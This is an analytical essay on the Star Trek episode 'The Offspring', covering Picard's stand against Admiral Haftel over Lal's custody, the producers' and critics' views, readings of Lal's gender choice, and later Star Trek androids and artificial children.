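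When Picard says he will take the matter to Starfleet himself, Haftel answers, "I am Starfleet!" (quoted on TV Tropes). Picard tells him that there are times when "men of good conscience cannot blindly follow orders", and that Haftel acknowledges the androids' sentience but ignores their personal liberties. "Order a man to turn his child over to the state?" Picard asks, and says this will not happen while he is Data's captain.

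The m0vie blog praises Picard's speech because he upholds the Federation's values out of conviction rather than upbringing. But his claim about the state is too strong as a general rule. States sometimes have to take children from parents who harm them, and a captain who always refused would protect cruel parents as well as good ones. Picard is right to refuse here because Haftel has not shown that Data harms Lal, and because Haftel wants to decide a dispute in which he is a party. An appeal to Haftel's superiors would at least have let someone else decide.

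Picard's complaint about ignored liberties covers Lal as well as Data, but the lines that follow are about a man, his child and his captain. That argument would protect Lal much less if Data had agreed to give her up and she had wanted to stay. Picard knows what she wants, because he asked her, yet he bases his refusal on her father's claim. Thoughts from the Mountaintop is a little generous in saying that only Picard seems to take Data's and Lal's wishes into account. In his first attempt at a compromise, he had assured Haftel that after Lal's formative stages Data would be "delighted to deliver her to Starfleet Research". He may only have been stalling, but he made that promise without consulting Lal.

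### Do androids' rights settle the matter?

Some viewers think there should have been no dispute. DeCandido reports that his housemates complained that the episode makes no sense because Picard had established androids' rights a year earlier. He answers that changing a law doesn't change attitudes, as formerly enslaved people found in the United States after the Civil War. Picard shows some of the same prejudice when he first meets Lal.

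This explains Haftel's tone and how he can concede that androids are sentient yet find it sentimental to call two of them a family. It doesn't explain why Starfleet Command would give him the power to take Lal. A simpler explanation is that the narrow ruling in "The Measure of a Man" didn't settle her legal status, although Picard tells Haftel that androids' rights "have been defined" and that he helped define them.

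Even a broader ruling would not have settled who should raise Lal. Human children have rights, and adults still go to court over where they will live. If everyone on the *Enterprise* had agreed that Lal was a person, Haftel could have argued that she would be better off elsewhere, instead of appealing to research. He would then have needed evidence about her welfare and a reason for making a research branch her guardian. Two American states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, went in the opposite direction from the fictional court and passed statutes that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence.

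No authority rules on Lal's custody. Picard is about to suggest that he and Haftel take the dispute to Starfleet together when Troi calls Data to the laboratory. Haftel goes too and asks Data whether he may help.

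## How critics, fans and later Star Trek stories received it

### What the makers thought of it

Within two months of the broadcast, two of the series' producers, Piller and Berman, disagreed about how good the episode was. Voters in the technical categories of the 1990 Emmy Awards would be watching repeats over two weekends, and Piller wanted "The Offspring" shown on the second. On 18 April he wrote to Berman that it was "a more 'serious' (and frankly better) episode than 'Yesterday's Enterprise'", the alternate-history war story that had aired just before it. Berman replied on 8 May that he preferred "Yesterday's Enterprise", and implied that the heads of the production departments did too. According to Memory Alpha, Piller got his repeat, though Eric Stillwell, who had helped devise the story of "Yesterday's Enterprise", later said that Berman had been right.

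Piller and Berman may have been judging the episodes by different standards. Piller admired the script and the performances. Berman could have agreed with him about the drama and still wanted the technical voters to see the other episode, because "The Offspring" was shot on standing sets to save money. In a 1997 online chat, Piller still named "The Offspring" as one of his favourites for its emotional force, along with "The Measure of a Man" and "The Inner Light".

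Snodgrass, who had rewritten the script from the first page, liked the episode least. She called it "fairly obvious and tired and stupid" and said she had not wanted to do it, because the series didn't need to repeat "The Measure of a Man" so soon.

Her complaint fits the last third of the episode best. A Starfleet researcher again wants an android, and Picard again argues for the android's rights. But most of "The Offspring" is about how to raise a child, which nobody discussed at the earlier hearing. Darren Mooney, reviewing the episode for the m0vie blog, sees the repetition as a sign of progress. He argues that Picard can now make the entire point of "The Measure of a Man" in one speech because by the third season the writers could take Data's rights for granted.

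Frakes, by contrast, gave the episode the strongest praise. In a 2001 interview he called it the best science-fiction episode ever written, and Fisher (2026) reports in *The First Star Trek* that it is still his favourite of those he has directed. Michael Dorn, who plays the Klingon officer Worf, counts it as one of his two favourites. Both men have reasons to be fond of the episode because they helped make it, and it began Frakes's second career as a director. Mary Wiseman, who joined the franchise decades later in *Star Trek: Discovery*, had no such stake when she chose it as her favourite and called it "a gorgeous story about what it means to have a child".

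### Reviews and rankings

DeCandido gives the episode 9 out of 10. He enjoys watching Data develop more than watching Lal, particularly as Data relives his own early discoveries while teaching her. Piller had asked for this emphasis when the staff rewrote the script. DeCandido thinks Todd makes the episode and that Coster, as Haftel, is one of its few flaws. He calls the admiral "such a straw bad guy" and so finds Picard's arguments with Starfleet less interesting.

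Calling Haftel's arguments "straw" is too harsh, because nobody aboard answers his point about keeping both androids on one ship. The word better describes his manner, which is so dismissive that viewers have little reason to listen even when he is right.

Several of DeCandido's readers defended Coster's performance as Haftel, mostly because of the scene where Haftel leaves the laboratory. Christopher L. Bennett said he had always found Coster powerful and moving there. Another reader thought the scene worked because Haftel had been so stern until then. A third found the change jarring because Haftel had spoken for an institution throughout the episode and suddenly became an individual.

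The scene is important because the attempt to save Lal happens off screen. Viewers learn how hard Data fought for her only from Haftel, who has the least reason to flatter him. Haftel calls Data remarkable, but he doesn't mention having ordered him to give Lal up or admit that the order was wrong.

Mooney calls the episode "a gem and a masterpiece", partly because of its modest scale. The episodes on either side of it introduced an alternate history and a long-running plot about Klingon politics, whereas this one is about a father and daughter. Mooney thinks it benefited from losing the Ferengi and the computer virus in Echevarria's first version. He also compares it with "The Child", in which Troi, like Data, becomes a single parent to a child who learns what it is to be human and then dies. He thinks "The Offspring" executes the story better, and dismisses "The Child" as clunky and sexist.

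He also discusses how Picard changes over three seasons. In the first-season episode "Datalore", Picard let another officer publicly question whether Data could be trusted. At the start of "The Measure of a Man", his first instinct was to encourage Data to go along with Maddox. In "The Offspring", Picard is uneasy about Lal but eventually refuses an admiral on Data's behalf. This change makes his early coldness towards her easier to accept as characterisation rather than a lapse by the writers.

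One reader of Mooney's review was in tears by the end of the episode, but mainly for Data. The reader found Lal cold and somehow false, and thought Haftel had a point about her aggressive manner. The children at Lal's school reacted to her in much the same way, so Todd's performance may have had its intended effect.

The episode usually does well in rankings without coming near the top. Relke (2006), in *Drones, Clones and Alpha Babes*, reports that it came eleventh in a 1994 *TV Guide* survey of the series' audience. One of DeCandido's readers said that it tends to miss the top ten, and guessed that people forget it because it follows "Yesterday's Enterprise". On 8 September 2026, sixty years after the first *Star Trek* broadcast, TVLine's *60 Best Star Trek Episodes In Franchise History, Ranked* (2026) put it 46th. In the entry, Dave Nemetz praises Todd and the story's turn from comedy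 into something touching. The 1994 survey covered only one series, while TVLine chose from six decades of *Star Trek*, so the lower ranking does not mean that the episode's reputation has fallen.

### Lal's choice of gender

Lal's choice of a sex and an appearance takes only a few minutes, but some viewers consider it the most important part of the episode. StarTrek.com marked the episode's 35th anniversary in 2025 with *How 'The Offspring' Perfectly Explores Gender and Choice*, a personal essay by a non-binary fan. The writer grew up in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when adults expected girls to follow rules about clothes, language and interests. Following these rules made the writer miserable, and breaking them led to fights. As a young teenager, the writer saw a repeat of "The Offspring" in which Data and Troi discuss Lal's gender as an ordinary part of growing up and everybody accepts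 Lal's decision.

The scholar David Greven is more critical. In a passage from his book *Gender and Sexuality in Star Trek*, quoted by the m0vie blog, he reads the scene as an allegory of gender reassignment that hints at later changes in public understanding. He credits Data with treating gender as part of Lal's appearance rather than her essential identity. But he objects that male and female are the only options, and that Lal feels inadequate until she has one of them.

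Greven's point counts against the essay's claim that nobody in *Star Trek* faces pressure to conform. Lal can choose her gender but can't go without one, although she has no biological need for either. One of Mooney's readers suspects that Data, who has spent his life trying to fit in, thinks Lal needs a gender for her own safety. That is plausible and fits the rest of her upbringing, in which he never seriously suggests that she could stop trying to seem human. Mooney accepts Greven's criticism but still thinks the scene is well ahead of the surrounding episodes, whose romances rely on very traditional roles. The StarTrek.com writer needed to hear at that age that choosing was allowed at all.

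Relke, who taught women's and gender studies at the University of Saskatchewan, notes that Soong built Data in his own image, while Data lets Lal choose her own form. But Relke thinks the choice of a female form marks the limit of the series' willingness to question gender. Data stands for pure reason, and she suggests that he appeals to women viewers partly because he can never fly into a rage. By becoming female, Lal joins what Relke ironically calls "the emotional sex". When Lal then develops emotions, she is "doomed", because the writers still thought of technology as masculine.

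Relke's reading fits Lal, who becomes female, feels and dies, and also Rayna, a female android in the original series who could not survive her first emotional crisis. But Lal would probably have died in any form, since the producers did not want a second android on the ship. The reading would be easier to test if the series had also let a male android start to feel by accident.

Relke is more convincing about Data, whom she calls "the best mother a father can be". When Lal is unhappy, Data asks a mother for advice rather than any of the fathers aboard. Relke says the obvious feminist objection is that films such as *Kramer vs. Kramer* had already made a habit of showing men as better at mothering than women. She is more interested in how Data's care crosses the line between human and machine, which she thinks prepared the way for later *Star Trek* parents.

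The people making the show were less open-minded than the holodeck scene suggests. Goldberg got her line changed, but Livingston vetoed the same-sex couple in the background. Mooney collects evidence about who made such decisions. Roddenberry asked the writer Ira Steven Behr to include same-sex couples in "Captain's Holiday", later in the same season, but Berman asked Behr to ignore him. Brannon Braga, who also wrote for the series, later explained the reluctance by saying that it was a family show, sold to stations one by one and shown at six o'clock in places like Salt Lake City. Moore blamed the people in charge of *Star Trek*, because the studio had always left them alone.

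Livingston's veto fits either explanation, because he was one of the people in charge but might have been thinking of the stations. The franchise first showed a same-sex kiss five years later, in *Deep Space Nine*, and had no regular same-sex relationship until 2017.

### Sequels and later androids

During the fifth season, the writers seriously considered bringing Lal back. According to Memory Alpha, Data's brother Lore would have stolen her body and tried to reactivate her with an emotion chip that Soong had built. The idea was rejected for unknown reasons. The chip would have been risky for Lal, whose brain collapsed when she began to feel emotions. The story would also have raised the question of whether Lal, revived without the memories that Data had taken into his own brain, was still his daughter. The painting that Data shows Lal does appear on an easel in his quarters in three episodes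 of that season, as a small reminder of her.

"The Embrace of Cold Architects", a short story by David R. George III, imagines what would have happened if Lal had lived. Data misses the cybernetics conference, so he finishes her later, shortly before an invasion by the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings who absorb other species by force. The Borg capture Picard and make him one of them, but he distracts them by concentrating on Lal and what her existence could mean. This gives Riker time to destroy their ship with Picard aboard. Lal's brain later starts to fail, but Soong repairs it. The Federation now knows how to make stable androids and begins building a race of them as soldiers, until Data destroys the prototypes so that his "children" will not be slaves. In George's story, Lal's survival leads to what Guinan warned about in "The Measure of a Man".

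In *Star Trek: Picard*, which began in 2020, Data has died, and a scientist has used material from his remains to create twin daughters, Dahj and Soji. Unlike Lal, they are made of flesh and blood, and at first they believe they are human. The Federation has banned synthetic people after a group of them attacked Mars. When Picard learns what Dahj is, he indirectly refers to Lal by remarking that Data "always wanted a daughter". The third season, in 2023, brings Data back in a new body that also contains part of Lal.

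Rebecca M. Rosen, writing on a health-humanities site, describes Data in the first season as the posthumous father of multitudes and Lal as the child who did not survive. She thinks the season values artificial people mainly as a way for a father to live on, and that it ties their claim to personhood to how closely their bodies resemble human ones. In "The Offspring," Data also wanted Lal to ensure his continuance. But Troi defended the featureless android as his child before it had a human face, so the episode seems bolder than the season about accepting a person who doesn't look human.

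Britt (2025), in *How One Star Trek Tearjerker Created Some Tricky Canon*, argues that "The Offspring" set a precedent that still complicates the franchise, in which sentient machines must almost always be rare. He sums up the rule as "One robot per show!" He says the producers would never have let Data keep a daughter for a whole season, so Lal's death was inevitable. Soji's treatment in the later series *Picard* suggests what might have happened to Lal had she lived. Soji was not killed, but her part shrank in the second season and she was absent from the third.

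Britt is persuasive about the pattern but less so about where it began. As he notes himself, an episode of the original series had already made convincing androids depend on the technology of a vanished alien species. "The Measure of a Man" also relied on nobody being able to make a second Data. "The Offspring" reinforced the pattern by showing a second android and then having her die. Later writers made exceptions, and both *The Next Generation* and the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* introduced more androids built by Soong. Britt adds that intelligent holograms have had a much easier time.

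The stories most like Lal's are about other kinds of artificial people. In "Drone", an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, an accident creates a Borg named One, and the former Borg Seven of Nine has to raise him. Because his existence endangers the ship, he refuses surgery that might save him. Relke pairs him with Lal as a child whose parent is as much machine as mother. TVLine ranks "Drone" 41st, five places above "The Offspring".

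In 2026, *Star Trek: Starfleet Academy* told a similar story in which the child survives. *Star Trek Just Confirmed 2026's Data Replacement*, on ComicBook.com, presents the show's character SAM, a hologram, as the latest of several outsiders, including Data, who want to understand humanity. In the episode "The Life of the Stars", her programming fails, and the only way to save her is for the Doctor, a hologram from *Voyager*, to raise her from the beginning. They live through her whole childhood together while a few moments pass for everyone else. Lal lived only a few weeks and may have died because she felt strong emotion too early, so a childhood like SAM's might have helped her.

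The showrunners told Britt, in *Why Star Trek Just Returned To An Underrated Tear-Jerker Episode From 1997*, that they were returning to *Voyager*'s "Real Life", in which the Doctor creates a holographic family and loses his daughter. Their story could easily be mistaken for a reply to "The Offspring". That episode may have influenced "Real Life", but the resemblance alone isn't enough to establish that.

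### Use in discussion of real AI

The evidence that "The Offspring" has entered discussion of real AI is weak. In April 2011, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* included it among the ten best *Star Trek* episodes about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding. This shows that a technology journalist thought the episode relevant, but he was writing for people who already like *Star Trek*. Philosophers such as Schwitzgebel and Garza reach the problems Data raises without drawing on Lal, and Franceschi and Romanzi's interest in her is linguistic.

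The episode has also appeared in coursework. *Week 6 Response* is a single paragraph by a student on a 2019 writing course for engineers at the City University of New York, whose instructor had presumably assigned the episode. One post cannot show how many teachers use the episode or what their students learn from it. The student relates it to real systems, asking how people can teach a machine to think for itself and still expect it to follow their rules. Picard's speech about liberty seems to have made little impression on the student, who worries about androids falling into enemy hands and concludes that AI should be "monitored closely", a view nearer to Haftel's than to Picard's.
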